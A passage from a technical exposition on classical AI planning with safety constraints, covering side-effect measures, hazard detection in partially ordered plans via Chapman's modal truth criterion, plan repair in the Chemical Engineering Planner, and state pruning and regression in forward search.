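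The translations were tested on 12 problems, which included the wildlife problem and problems from adapted versions of three standard planning domains, in which aircraft carry passengers, robots paint floor tiles and hoists move crates. The table shows five of them. Each cell gives the result of ordinary planning, then the result when the planner minimized that cell's measure.

| Problem | Facts changed | Policies blocked | Goals blocked |
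|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 17 → 13 | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 |
| Aircraft, problem C | 5 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Floor painting, problem A | 6 → 2 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Floor painting, problem C | 5 → 1 | 8 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Storage, problem C | 14 → 10 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 0 |

Changing fewer facts did not reliably help the other agents. In the wildlife problem, the fluent-preserving plan changed four fewer facts than the ordinary plan but still blocked all three goals. In floor-painting problem A, it changed two facts instead of six but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Directly minimizing blocked goals worked better, leaving only one goal blocked, in the wildlife problem. But ordinary planning blocked a goal in only five of the 12 problems, and three of those were the same storage problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. The results show that the method can work, but give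 little indication of how often it would help elsewhere.

Planning with the translations was also slow, taking between about 5 and 164 seconds per problem, not counting the translation itself, while ordinary planning took half a second or less. Tripling the number of objects in the storage problem by adding irrelevant ones raised the time to find a fluent-preserving plan from 7 seconds to 164. Weld and Etzioni were right that optimization takes a lot of computation, although small problems of this kind can now be solved.

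All three measures rank below the goal, as restore does. A plan must achieve the goal before its side effects count, so if every plan that fetches the coffee breaks the vase, the robot breaks the vase. Only a hard constraint such as dont-disturb would rule out those plans. The measures also don't count effects in intermediate states. A plan that creates an explosive mixture and then clears it would count as having no side effects if every fact returned to its initial value.

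Klassen and colleagues also note that their method considers only the next goal someone pursues, not a series of goals, and assumes that the other agents wait until the plan is finished. Protecting the listed goals may also make unlisted ones harder to achieve. And a planner cannot count a broken vase if its model has no fact for whether the vase is broken. Models written by hand for one task often leave out such facts. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become a more important problem for future planners, and calls on planning researchers to develop algorithms for it. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) address side effects in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

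An agent can also ask the user which changes matter. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh) studies an agent that knows some side effects are safe and is unsure about others. If the agent cannot complete its task with only the side effects it knows are safe, it asks the user about the others, using as few questions as possible, until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

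## Finding a hazard in a partially ordered plan

Weld and Etzioni's planner evaluates each action by its own effects, before it has placed the other steps. A planner can also check whether any linearization of the unfinished plan passes through a hazardous state.

The obvious way to find a hazard is to list every linearization of the plan and check its states, but ten unordered steps have 10! = 3,628,800 linearizations, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Many of these orders pass through the same states, so the planner could instead consider each possible set of completed steps. Ten unordered steps have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets, and the number doubles with every additional unordered step. A set also doesn't always determine the state. If one step opens a valve and another closes it, the valve's position after both depends on which came last.

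### Necessary and possible truth

To avoid listing all these cases, a planner can check whether a fact holds at a particular point in the plan, such as just before a certain step. The fact is *necessarily true* there if it is true in every linearization, and *possibly true* if it is true in at least one. If some steps contain variables without values, "every" and "at least one" refer to combinations of a linearization and a permitted choice of values.

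Nebel and Backstrom, in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, give the example of a robot that starts in a hall with some coins and an almost empty battery. In three steps, it goes to room A, makes a phone call and returns. In three others, it goes to room B, charges the battery and returns. The plan does not order the two groups relative to each other, so it has 20 linearizations. In this model, a step whose preconditions fail has no effect.

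The call possibly succeeds, but not necessarily. If the robot is still in room B when the step to room A comes up, that step does nothing, and the call can fail too. Charging a full battery would damage it, but the battery starts almost empty and the plan charges it only once, so "battery damaged" is not possibly true under any ordering of the steps. A hazard test has to show that φ, likewise, is not possibly true at any point in the plan.

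### The modal truth criterion

Chapman's modal truth criterion determines whether a fact is necessarily true without listing the linearizations. In a plan without variables, fact *p* is necessarily true just before step *s* if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Some step *E* that makes *p* true comes before *s* in every linearization. This step is the *establisher*, and it can be the dummy step *Start*.
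2. For every step *C* that makes *p* false and could come before *s*, some step *W* that makes *p* true comes between *C* and *s* in every linearization. *C* is a *clobberer* and *W* is a *white knight*.

Let *x* ≺ *y* mean that the ordering constraints force *x* to come before *y*. In symbols, the criterion is

∃*E* [*E* ≺ *s* ∧ *p* ∈ add(*E*)] ∧ ∀*C* [(*C* ≠ *s* ∧ ¬(*s* ≺ *C*) ∧ *p* ∈ del(*C*)) → ∃*W* (*C* ≺ *W* ≺ *s* ∧ *p* ∈ add(*W*))],

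where ∃ means "there is some", ∀ means "for every" and → means "implies".

The two conditions are sufficient. If any step before *s* makes *p* false in a linearization, a white knight comes between the last such step and *s*, so *p* is true when *s* begins. If no step before *s* makes *p* false, the establisher's effect lasts until *s*. Both conditions are also necessary. Without an establisher, *p* is false at the start and every step that makes it true can be ordered after *s*. If a clobberer has no white knight, some linearization puts it before *s* and puts every step that could restore *p* either before the clobberer or after *s*.

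Variables complicate the second condition. The step "close valve *v*" is a clobberer for "valve 1 is open" only if *v* turns out to be valve 1. A later step "open valve *v*" can be its white knight, because it reopens valve 1 whenever the first step closed it.

White knights allow the criterion to establish some conditions that causal links cannot. Suppose two unordered maintenance jobs each switch a ventilation fan off and then on again. The last of the four steps always switches the fan on, so the fan is necessarily running at the end. But no causal link can establish this, because a link from either "on" step to *Finish* is threatened by the other job's "off" step.

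Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, use a plan of this shape, which they credit to Mark Drummond, to explain when white knights matter. A planner building a plan can do without them, because it can put one job before the other and lose only some flexibility. But a program that has to decide whether an existing partially ordered plan is correct needs something like the white-knight condition, unless it checks every linearization. A hazard test also has to judge an existing plan, and if it relied on causal links alone, it would report that the fan might be off at the end.

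### Combinations of facts

Most avoid conditions combine several facts, and checking the facts one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose one step makes *p* true and *q* false, and another makes *q* true and *p* false. If the steps are unordered, the final state contains either *p* or *q*, depending on which step comes last. Each fact is possibly true at the end, but they are never true together.

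A three-way valve starts shut and can connect a vessel to an acid tank or a base tank, but not both at once. One step turns it to the acid and another turns it to the base. If the avoid condition is "acid connected and base connected", a planner that checks the two facts separately finds that each is possible and raises a false alarm.

Writing □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly", the rules for "and" are

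□(*p* ∧ *q*) if and only if □*p* and □*q*;

◇(*p* ∧ *q*) implies ◇*p* and ◇*q*, but not the reverse.

The first rule lets a planner check a step's preconditions one by one, since all of them must hold in every linearization. A hazard test needs the second rule, which rules out a hazard if any fact in the combination is impossible. Even if every fact is possible, the planner still has to find out whether a single linearization makes them all true at the same moment.

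The formula "φ₁ or φ₂", by contrast, is possibly true exactly when at least one of its parts is. A planner can therefore rewrite any avoid condition as a list of alternative combinations and test each one separately, although a complicated formula can produce a long list.

For a combination *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ, an exact joint test is possible if the plan has no variables or conditional effects and every linearization can run:

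1. For each fact *p*ᵢ, choose a step *E*ᵢ that makes it true. *Start* counts as a step.
2. Collect the chosen steps and all the steps that must come before any of them. Postpone every other step until after the suspected hazard.
3. If a collected step makes *p*ᵢ false, require it to come before *E*ᵢ.
4. If these requirements and the plan's own ordering constraints form no cycle, the hazard is possible. If they do form a cycle, try another choice in the first step.

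If every choice leads to a cycle, the hazard is impossible, because any hazardous linearization would provide a choice without a cycle. That choice would be the last step to make each fact true before the hazard. The table applies the test to the three-way valve and to the heater and compressor. "Compressor off" counts as a fact that *Start* makes true.

| Plan | Suspected hazard | Steps chosen | New requirements | Result |
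|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve turns unordered | Acid and base connected | Turn to acid, turn to base | Each turn before the other | Impossible |
| Heater and compressor unordered | Heater on, compressor off | Start heater, *Start* | None | Possible |
| Compressor before heater | Heater on, compressor off | Start heater, *Start* | Start compressor before *Start* | Impossible |

With *n* steps and *k* facts, there are at most (*n* + 1)ᵏ choices to try. Ten steps and two facts require at most 121 quick checks for cycles, compared with 3,628,800 linearizations. With four facts the limit is 14,641, which exceeds the 1,024 sets of completed steps. The method therefore suits hazards that involve only a few facts, like the heater without the compressor.

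### Steps that cannot run

The joint test assumes that every linearization can run, which is rarely true of an unfinished plan because some preconditions usually have no supplier yet. Chapman's treatment of possible truth had the same problem. He proved his criterion for necessary truth and claimed that swapping "necessary" and "possible" throughout would give the criterion for possible truth. The claim relies on *modal duality*, the principle that *p* is necessarily true exactly when "not *p*" is not possibly true.

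Kambhampati and Nau showed that duality fails for these plans. In their example, blocks A, B and C are on a table. One step puts A on B and another puts B on C, and the plan doesn't say which comes first. A block can move only if nothing is on top of it, so the only order that can run to the end puts B on C and then A on B. "A is not on B" is therefore not possibly true at the end. By duality, "A is on B" should then be necessarily true, but it isn't, because the other order gets stuck and never produces a final state.

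The swapped criterion can also give a wrong answer. Suppose A starts on the table, one step puts A on B, and another moves A from B back to the table. Under the swapped criterion, A could be on B at the end because the step that puts it there could come last. But the other step can't run until A is on B, so the only order that works leaves A on the table. The swapped criterion is therefore necessary but not sufficient for possible truth. A hazard test that used it for a single fact could raise false alarms but would not miss a real hazard.

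One remedy is to ignore preconditions and ask what would be true if every step could run. Kambhampati and Nau call this *conditional truth*. Duality then holds again, and both versions of the criterion are correct. Kambhampati and Nau compare the difficulty of the questions as follows.

| What the model assumes | Is *p* necessarily true? | Is *p* possibly true? |
|---|---|---|
| A step cannot run if a precondition fails | Polynomial | NP-hard |
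| Preconditions are ignored | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Every step can run, but its effects depend on the state | Co-NP-hard | NP-hard |

"Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the plan's length. For example, checking one fact in a plan of length *n* while ignoring preconditions takes time proportional to at most *n*³. No one knows a polynomial method for any NP-hard or co-NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

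The proof for possible truth builds a plan from a Boolean formula. For each variable, the plan has two unordered steps, one that sets the variable to true and one that sets it to false. Whichever comes last decides the value, so the linearizations cover every assignment. Later steps evaluate the parts of the formula. Deciding whether a certain fact can be false at the end then amounts to deciding whether any assignment satisfies the formula, which is NP-hard.

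The polynomial result for necessary truth also depends on Chapman's assumption that there is an unlimited supply of objects a variable could stand for. Kambhampati and Nau proved that if the supply is finite, deciding necessary truth is co-NP-hard, even for steps without conditional effects. A plant has a finite number of valves, so a planner that has not yet chosen *v* in "close valve *v*" can face this harder problem.

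### What a fast test can guarantee

These results mean that no hazard test can run in polynomial time on every plan, find every hazard and raise no false alarms, unless P = NP. For finished plans whose actions have no conditional effects or variables, however, Nebel and Backstrom proved that a program can check in polynomial time whether every linearization runs and reaches the goal. If a plan passes this check, preconditions don't rule out any of its linearizations, so the joint test gives exact answers.

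Nebel and Backstrom found that validating a whole plan is easier than predicting the outcome of a single step. If steps with failed preconditions have no effect, predicting whether a fact is possibly true is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are easy to check), even when each step has one precondition, adds one fact and deletes one fact. Every step's preconditions hold in a valid plan, so the planner never has to work out which steps would fail.

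For an unfinished plan, the practical choice is to ignore preconditions and accept some false alarms. Discarding every linearization that currently gets stuck would be unsafe. *On the Nature of Modal Truth Criteria in Planning* (Kambhampati and Nau, 1994), an earlier and shorter version of their paper, gives an example credited to Bäckström that helps show why. Step *a* makes *p* false, and two unordered steps follow it: *b* makes *p* true, and *c* requires *p* to be false. In the order *a*, *b*, *c*, the plan gets stuck at *c*, after *b* has made *p* true. If *p* is part of a hazard, that hazard comes before the failure. The planner might also later insert a step between *b* and *c* that makes *p* false again, and the order would then run to the end.

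Conditional effects can make it take a lot of computation to determine exactly whether even a finished plan contains a hazard. A cautious test could assume that a conditional effect occurs whenever it would contribute to a hazard and doesn't occur whenever it would remove one. This keeps the test fast, but in a plant where opening a valve has many possible results, the planner could spend much of its time on hazards that can't happen.

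### The test in the Chemical Engineering Planner

The Chemical Engineering Planner (CEP) runs its hazard test while it is still building the plan. In each cycle, as Batres and colleagues describe it, the program

1. takes a goal from its list of unsolved goals;
2. solves the goal, handing any goal about the flow of a chemical to a separate valve-sequencing routine;
3. resolves conflicts between the new steps and the earlier ones;
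4. checks the resulting plan against its restrictions, and repairs the plan if it could violate one.

The conflicts in the third step concern facts that some part of the plan needs. CEP deals with these conflicts before it tests for hazards, and the orderings it adds rule out some linearizations. One restriction in the review forbids starting a heat exchanger before its pump. If the plan leaves these two steps unordered, some linearizations violate the restriction and others don't, so CEP has to reason about the partial order instead of simulating a single sequence.

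Batres and colleagues say that this reasoning is "largely based on Chapman's modal truth criterion". They think the algorithms for finding and repairing hazards are probably correct and complete, but only empirical tests support this. Soutter and Chung, two of the review's four authors, built the planner.

Such tests are weak evidence of completeness. A missed hazard can go unnoticed unless someone checks the plan independently, and a false alarm may show up only as an unnecessary ordering or an extra step. Chapman's criterion for possible truth also looked convincing until Kambhampati and Nau found plans on which it fails. A proof for CEP would have to handle the same two difficulties (combinations of facts, and linearizations that can't run) as well as conditional effects.

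### When to run the test

A planner could save time by ignoring avoid conditions until it has a finished plan, but it may never find a safe plan if it simply rejects each hazardous one and looks for another. In the heater problem, a planner like UCPOP leaves the two start-up steps unordered, because no threat makes it order them. After rejecting this plan, it has no reason to consider the same two steps with the compressor first. When the final check finds a hazard, the planner therefore has to repair the plan or settle for one safe linearization.

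The second option takes little computation. Kambhampati and Nau describe a stopping rule in which the planner picks one complete order at random from the current plan and returns it if it solves the problem. A hazard check is easy to add because the planner can inspect the states of that single sequence directly. The planner may stop earlier than it otherwise would, since only one order has to work, but it can miss a safe order that the current plan already allows. In the methane and chlorine example, only three of the 24 orders are safe, so a random choice has a one-in-eight chance of being safe.

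Testing the plan after every refinement makes each refinement take longer, but may reduce the number the planner has to try. Kambhampati and Nau note that, in planning generally, the total time is the time per refinement multiplied by the number of refinements. In the truck-and-hopper problem, a planner that tests early can detect the danger as soon as it adds a step that moves a truck. Otherwise, it can build a complete plan around keeping the hopper open and then have to undo that decision.

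A danger found by an early test may be temporary. If the heater and compressor are unordered, a causal link that the planner adds later for another reason might put the compressor first. An immediate repair would then have been unnecessary, and any steps it added would bring new preconditions to satisfy. CEP avoids some unnecessary repairs by waiting until it has solved a goal and resolved the conflicts.

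A planner doesn't have to repeat the whole test every time it changes the plan. If the test ignores preconditions, a new ordering constraint can't create a hazard, because it only removes linearizations. Choosing a value for a variable can't create one either. A new step can, but in a model without conditional effects it must make at least one of the hazard's facts true. After adding a step, the planner therefore only has to test the avoid conditions that contain a fact the step makes true.

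Another approach is to keep more information about states in the plan itself. Kvarnström's *Planning for Loosely Coupled Agents Using Partial Order Forward-Chaining* attaches a partially defined state to each action in a partially ordered plan. Each agent carries out its own actions in a fixed sequence, but the order between different agents' actions is only partly fixed. If one of a hazard's facts is false in such a state, the planner can rule out the hazard at that point. It would need the joint test only where the relevant facts are still unknown.

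## Repairing a plan that could pass through a hazard

When the joint test finds a possible hazard, it pairs each fact in the avoid condition with a step that makes it true, and gives an order of steps in which all the facts hold at once. The last of the paired steps in that order completes the hazard. In the unordered heater and compressor plan, *Start* makes "compressor off" true and *start heater* makes "heater on" true, so *start heater* completes the hazard.

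A repair must either make one of the other facts false before the completing step or prevent that step from making its own fact true. If all the facts are already true at *Start*, no repair exists, because no step can come before *Start*.

### Four kinds of repair

The simplest repair is to add an ordering constraint, which works if the plan already contains a step that makes one of the hazard's facts false. The planner puts that step after the one that makes the fact true and before the one that completes the hazard. *Start compressor* makes "compressor off" false and already comes after *Start*, so the planner only has to put it before *start heater*.

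An ordering constraint adds no subgoals, threats or hazards, but it may rule out the order that another repair needs. If it forms a cycle with the existing constraints, the planner has to try a different step, fact or kind of repair. The constraint also does not protect the fact, so if the planner later inserts a step that stops the compressor just before *start heater*, the hazard returns even though the plan still satisfies the constraint.

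If the step that would complete the hazard contains a variable, restricting that variable may be enough to prevent it. Suppose pipe 1 is full of methane, the plan contains the step "send chlorine through pipe *v*", and the two gases must never be in the same pipe. The constraint *v* ≠ pipe 1 removes the hazard without adding a step. This fails if the chlorine has to reach a reactor and pipe 1 is the only pipe that leads there.

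As Penberthy and Weld describe, UCPOP immediately checks whether a plan's constraints on variables are consistent and abandons the plan if they are not. It never treats these constraints as subgoals. The check can be hard when the plant has a fixed number of pipes. If certain pairs of steps must use different pipes, deciding whether three pipes are enough is equivalent to deciding whether the points of a graph can be colored with three colors so that connected points differ, an NP-complete problem.

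The planner can also add a precondition to the completing step. For the heater, it adds "compressor on" to *start heater*, which creates a subgoal. If *start compressor* supplies this fact, the planner gets the same order as before, plus a causal link that keeps the compressor on until the heater starts. A later step that stops the compressor would still need its own precondition, "heater off". If the planner cannot supply the new precondition or protect its link, it tries to make another fact in the avoid condition false. If the completing step has a conditional effect, the planner can instead make the effect's condition false, which is called confrontation.

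These preconditions apply to a single step in a single plan, unlike those a modeler might write into every action, and the planner adds them only where its test has found a possible hazard.

If no step in the plan makes any of the facts false in time, the planner can insert a new step that does. In the chlorine example, it could purge pipe 1 by flushing out the methane with a harmless gas. The new step has its own preconditions, such as a supply of the gas and an open vent, and its effects may threaten existing links or complete other hazards. If no available action can make a particular fact false, the planner tries the next fact. If every repair fails, it returns to an earlier decision, such as the decision to send chlorine through a pipe at all.

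The Chemical Engineering Planner (CEP) combines the last two repairs. Batres and colleagues explain that it can create a new action by adding a precondition to an existing action. The planner then looks for a step to achieve that precondition, as it would for any other subgoal. CEP can also restrict the variables of an action already in the plan.

### The repair loop

The following procedure adds these repairs to a planner like UCPOP.

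```
refine(plan):
    if a step threatens a causal link:
        choose a way to protect the link
    else if an avoid condition could become true:
        choose a hazard, then one of the four repairs
    else if a precondition has no supplier:
        choose an existing or new step and add a causal link
    else:
        return plan

    if the orderings form a cycle or a variable has no possible value:
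        fail
    return refine(plan)
```

If a choice leads to failure, the planner restores the plan as it was before that choice and tries the next option. When no options remain, it backtracks to the previous choice. Each call to *refine* starts by rechecking the causal links and avoid conditions, so a repair that causes a new problem leads to another repair or to backtracking.

The procedure adds steps, links and constraints to a plan and removes them only by backtracking, so two repairs can't endlessly replace each other. If avoiding one hazard requires A before B and avoiding another requires B before A, the two constraints form a cycle and the planner abandons that version of the plan.

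### Repairing the truck-and-hopper plan

In the truck-and-hopper problem, the two trucks must swap places. The bay can never hold both trucks, and it can never be empty while the hopper is open. Each action can be taken only when the fact it makes true is false.

A planner that considers only the goals begins with two unordered steps, *first leaves* and *second arrives*. The initial state supplies the remaining goal, "hopper open", so the planner links *start* to *finish* for that goal. No step threatens a link, but both orders of the two steps are hazardous.

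An ordering constraint can remove only one of the two hazards. Putting *first leaves* before *second arrives* keeps the trucks apart but guarantees an empty bay under the open hopper. The opposite order keeps the bay occupied but guarantees that both trucks will be in it at once.

Suppose the planner puts *first leaves* before *second arrives*. The remaining hazard is that the hopper is open while both trucks are away. *First leaves* would bring this about unless the hopper were already closed or the second truck were already in the bay. Having the second truck in the bay before the first has left is the other hazard, so the planner has to close the hopper. It adds "hopper closed" as a precondition of *first leaves* and inserts *close*, since no existing step can achieve this precondition.

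*Close* threatens the link that keeps the hopper open from *start* to *finish*. The planner cannot move *close* before *start* or after *finish*, and there is no variable to restrict, so it has to backtrack to the point where it chose *start* to supply "hopper open". It adds a new step, *open*, to supply that goal instead. Backtracking has undone the later repairs, so the planner makes them again. *Open* requires a closed hopper, and *close* can supply this condition to both *open* and *first leaves*.

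The new step causes two more problems. First, *open* could come between *close* and *first leaves* and break the link that keeps the hopper closed. *Open* cannot come before *close*, which supplies its precondition, so the planner orders it after *first leaves*. Second, *open* could still come before *second arrives*, which would leave the hopper open over an empty bay again. Because *second arrives* makes "second truck away" false, the planner removes this hazard just by ordering that step before *open*.

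The table shows how the causal links change.

| Fact | Link before the repairs | Link after the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| First truck in bay | start → first leaves | unchanged |
| Second truck away | start → second arrives | unchanged |
| First truck away | first leaves → finish | unchanged |
| Second truck in bay | second arrives → finish | unchanged |
| Hopper open at the end | start → finish | open → finish |
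| Hopper open before closing | none | start → close |
| Hopper closed as the first truck leaves | none | close → first leaves |
| Hopper closed before opening | none | close → open |

The only remaining linearization is *close*, *first leaves*, *second arrives*, *open*. A final test confirms that it is safe. "Hopper open" can come from either *start* or *open*. If it comes from *start*, *close* makes it false before the first truck leaves. If it comes from *open*, the second truck is already in the bay.

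This derivation takes the useful option at each choice. A program might first explore many others, such as sending the first truck away and bringing it back.

### Inserting a step in the middle

The planner adds *close* after choosing the two truck movements, but *close* comes first in the finished plan. In a partially ordered plan, inserting a step like this requires only a few ordering constraints and another check for threats and hazards.

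A forward planner that always adds actions at the end cannot make this repair. It computes each state from the one before, so inserting *close* at the beginning would change every later state. The planner would have to recompute those states and recheck the preconditions and safety of every later action. Batres and colleagues note that forward planners for plant procedures relied on adding actions only at the end when they evaluated safety. As of 2002, none of those systems had tried to insert actions into the middle.

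Forward search can still solve the truck problem by backtracking to the start and closing the hopper first. Batres and colleagues consider an exhaustive forward search correct and complete but too slow for practical use. The plant planners they describe saved time by considering only actions that seemed useful for the goals. Such a planner may never try closing the hopper, because the goal requires it to be open. It fails because it filters actions this way and can add them only to the end of the plan.

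Some later forward planners are more flexible about the order of actions. When POPF, a planner described by King's College London, applies a new action, it adds only the ordering constraints needed to resolve threats, so the new action does not have to come after every action already in the plan. Kvarnström's planner is similarly flexible about the order of different agents' actions.

### What a proof would need

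Batres and colleagues say that CEP combines "technically complete solutions" to planning, valve sequencing and hazard avoidance. Empirical tests cannot support a claim that strong about hazard avoidance.

If the planner returns a plan only after the whole plan passes a hazard test, and the test never misses a hazard, the plan is safe no matter how the planner chose its repairs. A bad repair can still waste time or prevent the planner from finding a solution.

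Penberthy and Weld prove UCPOP correct with a loop invariant, a statement that remains true each time the program repeats its main loop. Their invariant is that the plan will be a solution if it satisfies all the remaining subgoals, so when none remain, the plan is a solution. A proof for CEP could use the stronger invariant that if the plan satisfies the remaining subgoals and the planner removes every remaining hazard, every linearization will run, reach the goal and avoid φ. The proof would also have to show that CEP's test finds every hazard.

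Completeness depends on the repairs. Suppose a safe sequence exists, and the unfinished plan can still grow into it. The test then reports that step *S* could complete a hazard. The safe sequence contains *S* too, but at least one of the hazard's facts must be false immediately afterward. In a model without conditional effects, there are two possibilities:

- *S* has a different value for one of its variables in the safe sequence, so it doesn't complete this hazard. The planner can restrict the variable accordingly.
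- Another of the hazard's facts is already false before *S*. The planner can make this a precondition of *S* and use the same supplier as the safe sequence.

At least one available repair therefore leaves the planner able to find the safe sequence. The argument also covers false alarms, because the repair only requires something that is already true in the safe sequence. But the argument holds only if the planner will try, if needed, every fact in the avoid condition, every relevant restriction and every possible supplier. If it tries only the first fact, or considers only existing steps as suppliers, it can miss the safe sequence.

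A repair may still remove other safe linearizations. Kambhampati and Nau explain that this doesn't make a planner incomplete, because a planner that searches through partially ordered plans only has to be able to find the complete sequences that solve the problem. If one repair excludes a safe linearization, the planner can reach it through a different repair.

Penberthy and Weld's completeness proof follows a similar strategy. They use a known solution to guide the planner's choices and reason by induction on the solution's length, removing its first step and treating the resulting state as a new initial state. This part of the proof would also work with avoid conditions, because the remaining states of a safe plan are safe too.

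However, their theorem applies only to solutions "with no extra steps". If only the goal matters, closing and reopening the hopper are extra steps, because the two truck movements are enough to achieve it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that UCPOP can find the safe four-step plan. A proof for CEP would have to count a step as necessary if removing it would make the plan hazardous.

When a chemical must flow somewhere, CEP's separate valve-sequencing routine returns a set of valve and pump goals for one route. That route may use a pipe needed for another chemical, so for CEP as a whole to be complete, the planner must also be able to go back and obtain every other usable route.

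### Translating the avoid conditions

Another way to get a guarantee is to translate the avoid conditions into an ordinary planning problem and solve it with a planner whose guarantee has already been proved. Baioletti, Milani and Marcugini (1998) describe such a translation for a significant part of their constraint language in *Encoding Planning Constraints into Partial Order Planning Domains*. It changes the actions and goals so that any classical planner can solve the problem, and converts the result back in linear time.

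Preconditions containing "or" complicate this approach for UCPOP. An action may need the precondition "not *p* or not *q*" to avoid "*p* and *q*". Penberthy and Weld's program could already handle such preconditions, but their proofs did not cover them.

One solution is to split the action into versions with simpler preconditions. *First leaves* becomes "first leaves while the hopper is closed" and "first leaves while the second truck is in the bay". The planner chooses between them as it would between any two actions. If the initial state is safe and every action that could complete a hazard is split this way, UCPOP's guarantees apply to the translated problem. Closing the hopper is no longer an extra step, because it supplies a precondition.

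The number of versions can grow quickly. If an action could complete ten hazards and the planner could prevent each in two ways, the action may need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. CEP avoids this growth by adding preconditions only when its test finds a possible hazard.

### Repairs that never end

A complete planner can still run forever. This can happen in the version of the truck problem without a hopper, where the bay must never be empty and never hold both trucks. The second truck must be in the bay before the first can leave, but the first must leave before the second can arrive. The planner cannot use the same two steps to satisfy both requirements, because their order would form a cycle. But it can insert an earlier departure of the first truck, which then requires an earlier arrival of the second, and so on, so the plan keeps growing even though each repair is reasonable on its own.

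A forward planner can detect that it has returned to an earlier state and stop exploring that path. A planner like UCPOP doesn't compute complete states, so it can't recognize the repetition as easily.

The planner can also get stuck even when a safe plan exists. If it always develops the most recent version of the plan, it may keep making repairs forever and never try the alternative that works. For example, an early plant planner could alternate endlessly between two purge chemicals. Penberthy and Weld's guarantee that UCPOP will find a solution therefore depends on a suitable search strategy. Their program uses A*, which compares unfinished plans by estimated total cost, or IDA*, which repeats a depth-first search with a gradually increasing cost limit. If longer plans cost more, neither strategy can keep extending one plan forever while a lower-cost solution is available.

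If no safe plan exists, these strategies may still never stop unless the planner limits the number of steps. The shortest safe plan never visits the same state twice, because removing the steps between the two visits would leave a shorter safe plan. With *N* safe states, the shortest safe plan therefore has at most *N* − 1 steps. The original truck problem has five safe states, so the limit is four steps, which is the length of its solution. The version without a hopper has two safe states, so the planner can conclude that no safe plan exists after checking plans of at most one step.

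The limit is less useful for larger problems. Twenty yes/no facts can describe 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, so ruling out a safe plan could mean considering plans with more than a million steps. In practice, an engineer would have to set a much lower limit on the number of steps or on the running time. If the planner reaches that limit without finding a safe procedure, one may still exist, so the failure does not prove the plant's design is at fault.

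## Avoiding states in forward search

A forward planner computes the complete state after each action, so it can check φ directly. In the truck-and-hopper problem, driving the first truck away would leave the hopper open over an empty bay, so the planner discards the resulting state.

### Discarding hazardous states

The simplest method, state pruning, adds one check to ordinary forward search.

```
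if φ is true in the initial state: report that no safe plan exists
waiting = {initial state}
while waiting is not empty:
    take a state s from waiting
    if s satisfies the goal: return the plan that led to s
    for each action whose preconditions hold in s:
        compute the next state s′
        if φ is false in s′ and s′ is new: add s′ to waiting
report that no safe plan exists
```

Only safe states enter the waiting list, so any plan the search returns avoids φ. Discarding unsafe states loses no solutions, because no safe plan passes through one. The number of states is finite, so if no safe plan exists, the search will prove it given enough time and memory.

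The check covers only the states between actions, but a robot arm can hit something halfway through a movement. *Combined Task and Motion Planning as Classical AI Planning* (Ferrer-Mestres, Francès and Geffner, 2016) handles this by storing the arm's last path as part of the state. A constraint requires that path to be clear of objects, so the planner rejects a movement that would cause a collision even if the arm's start and end positions are both safe. A program computes the possible collisions before the search, so the planner only has to look them up.

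### Turning φ into preconditions

A planner can also rule out a hazardous state before computing it. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, present a program, TCORE, that regresses "not φ" through every action and adds the result to that action's preconditions. To regress a formula through action *a*, it replaces each fact *f* with

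Γ*f*(*a*) ∨ (*f* ∧ ¬Γ¬*f*(*a*)),

where Γ*f*(*a*) is the condition under which *a* makes *f* true, and Γ¬*f*(*a*) the condition under which *a* makes it false. In words, *f* is true after the action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action leaves it alone.

Take the action *first leaves* in the truck problem. Let A mean that the first truck is in the bay, B that the second truck is in the bay, and H that the hopper is open. The avoid condition is

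φ = (A ∧ B) ∨ (H ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬B).

*First leaves* always makes A false and changes nothing else, so regression replaces A with "false" and keeps B and H. The formula becomes

(false ∧ B) ∨ (H ∧ true ∧ ¬B) = H ∧ ¬B.

The action therefore leads to a hazard exactly when the hopper is open and the second truck is away. The added precondition is the negation of this, ¬H ∨ B, which requires the hopper to be closed or the second truck to be in the bay. Neither is true at the start, so the first truck can't leave yet.

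The same rule works for conditional effects. Suppose opening a valve lets methane into a vessel only if the pipe behind it contains methane, and φ is "the vessel contains methane and chlorine". Regression replaces "the vessel contains methane" with "the pipe or the vessel contains methane". The planner may then open the valve only if the vessel contains no chlorine or neither the pipe nor the vessel contains methane. The modeler no longer has to find such preconditions by hand, and can rerun the program whenever someone adds an action.

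Adding "not φ" itself to every precondition makes the planner detect each violation one step late, when it has already reached the hazardous state and no action is available there. Mantenoglou and colleagues compared this approach with regression on 280 problems with several kinds of constraint. Regression reduced the average number of states that the planner expanded in 10 of 14 problem sets, and made planning faster in 161 of the 234 problems that both approaches solved. But it solved slightly fewer problems overall, 238 against 246, because the regressed preconditions were sometimes long and slowed the planner down.

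A planning problem can also count dangers instead of forbidding them. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) uses a counter that certain actions increase if they happen in dangerous circumstances, and the goal limits the counter's final value. A planner that checks this limit only at the goal may spend time extending a plan that has already exceeded it.

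### Safe states that lead nowhere

None of these methods detects a trap, a safe state from which every route to the goal passes through a hazard. Suppose an operator has to light the burner in a furnace, and φ is "burner lit and furnace not purged". The only nitrogen cylinder holds enough gas for one job. The operator can use it to purge the furnace, clean a drain or flush a filter. The operator can also freely open and close ten sampling valves, which affect nothing else.

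```
                purge furnace                light burner
cylinder full ----------------> purged ----------------> goal
   |
   |  clean drain      1,024 safe states    light burner
   +-----------------> furnace unpurged ----------------> hazard
   |
   |  flush filter     1,024 safe states    light burner
   +-----------------> furnace unpurged ----------------> hazard
```

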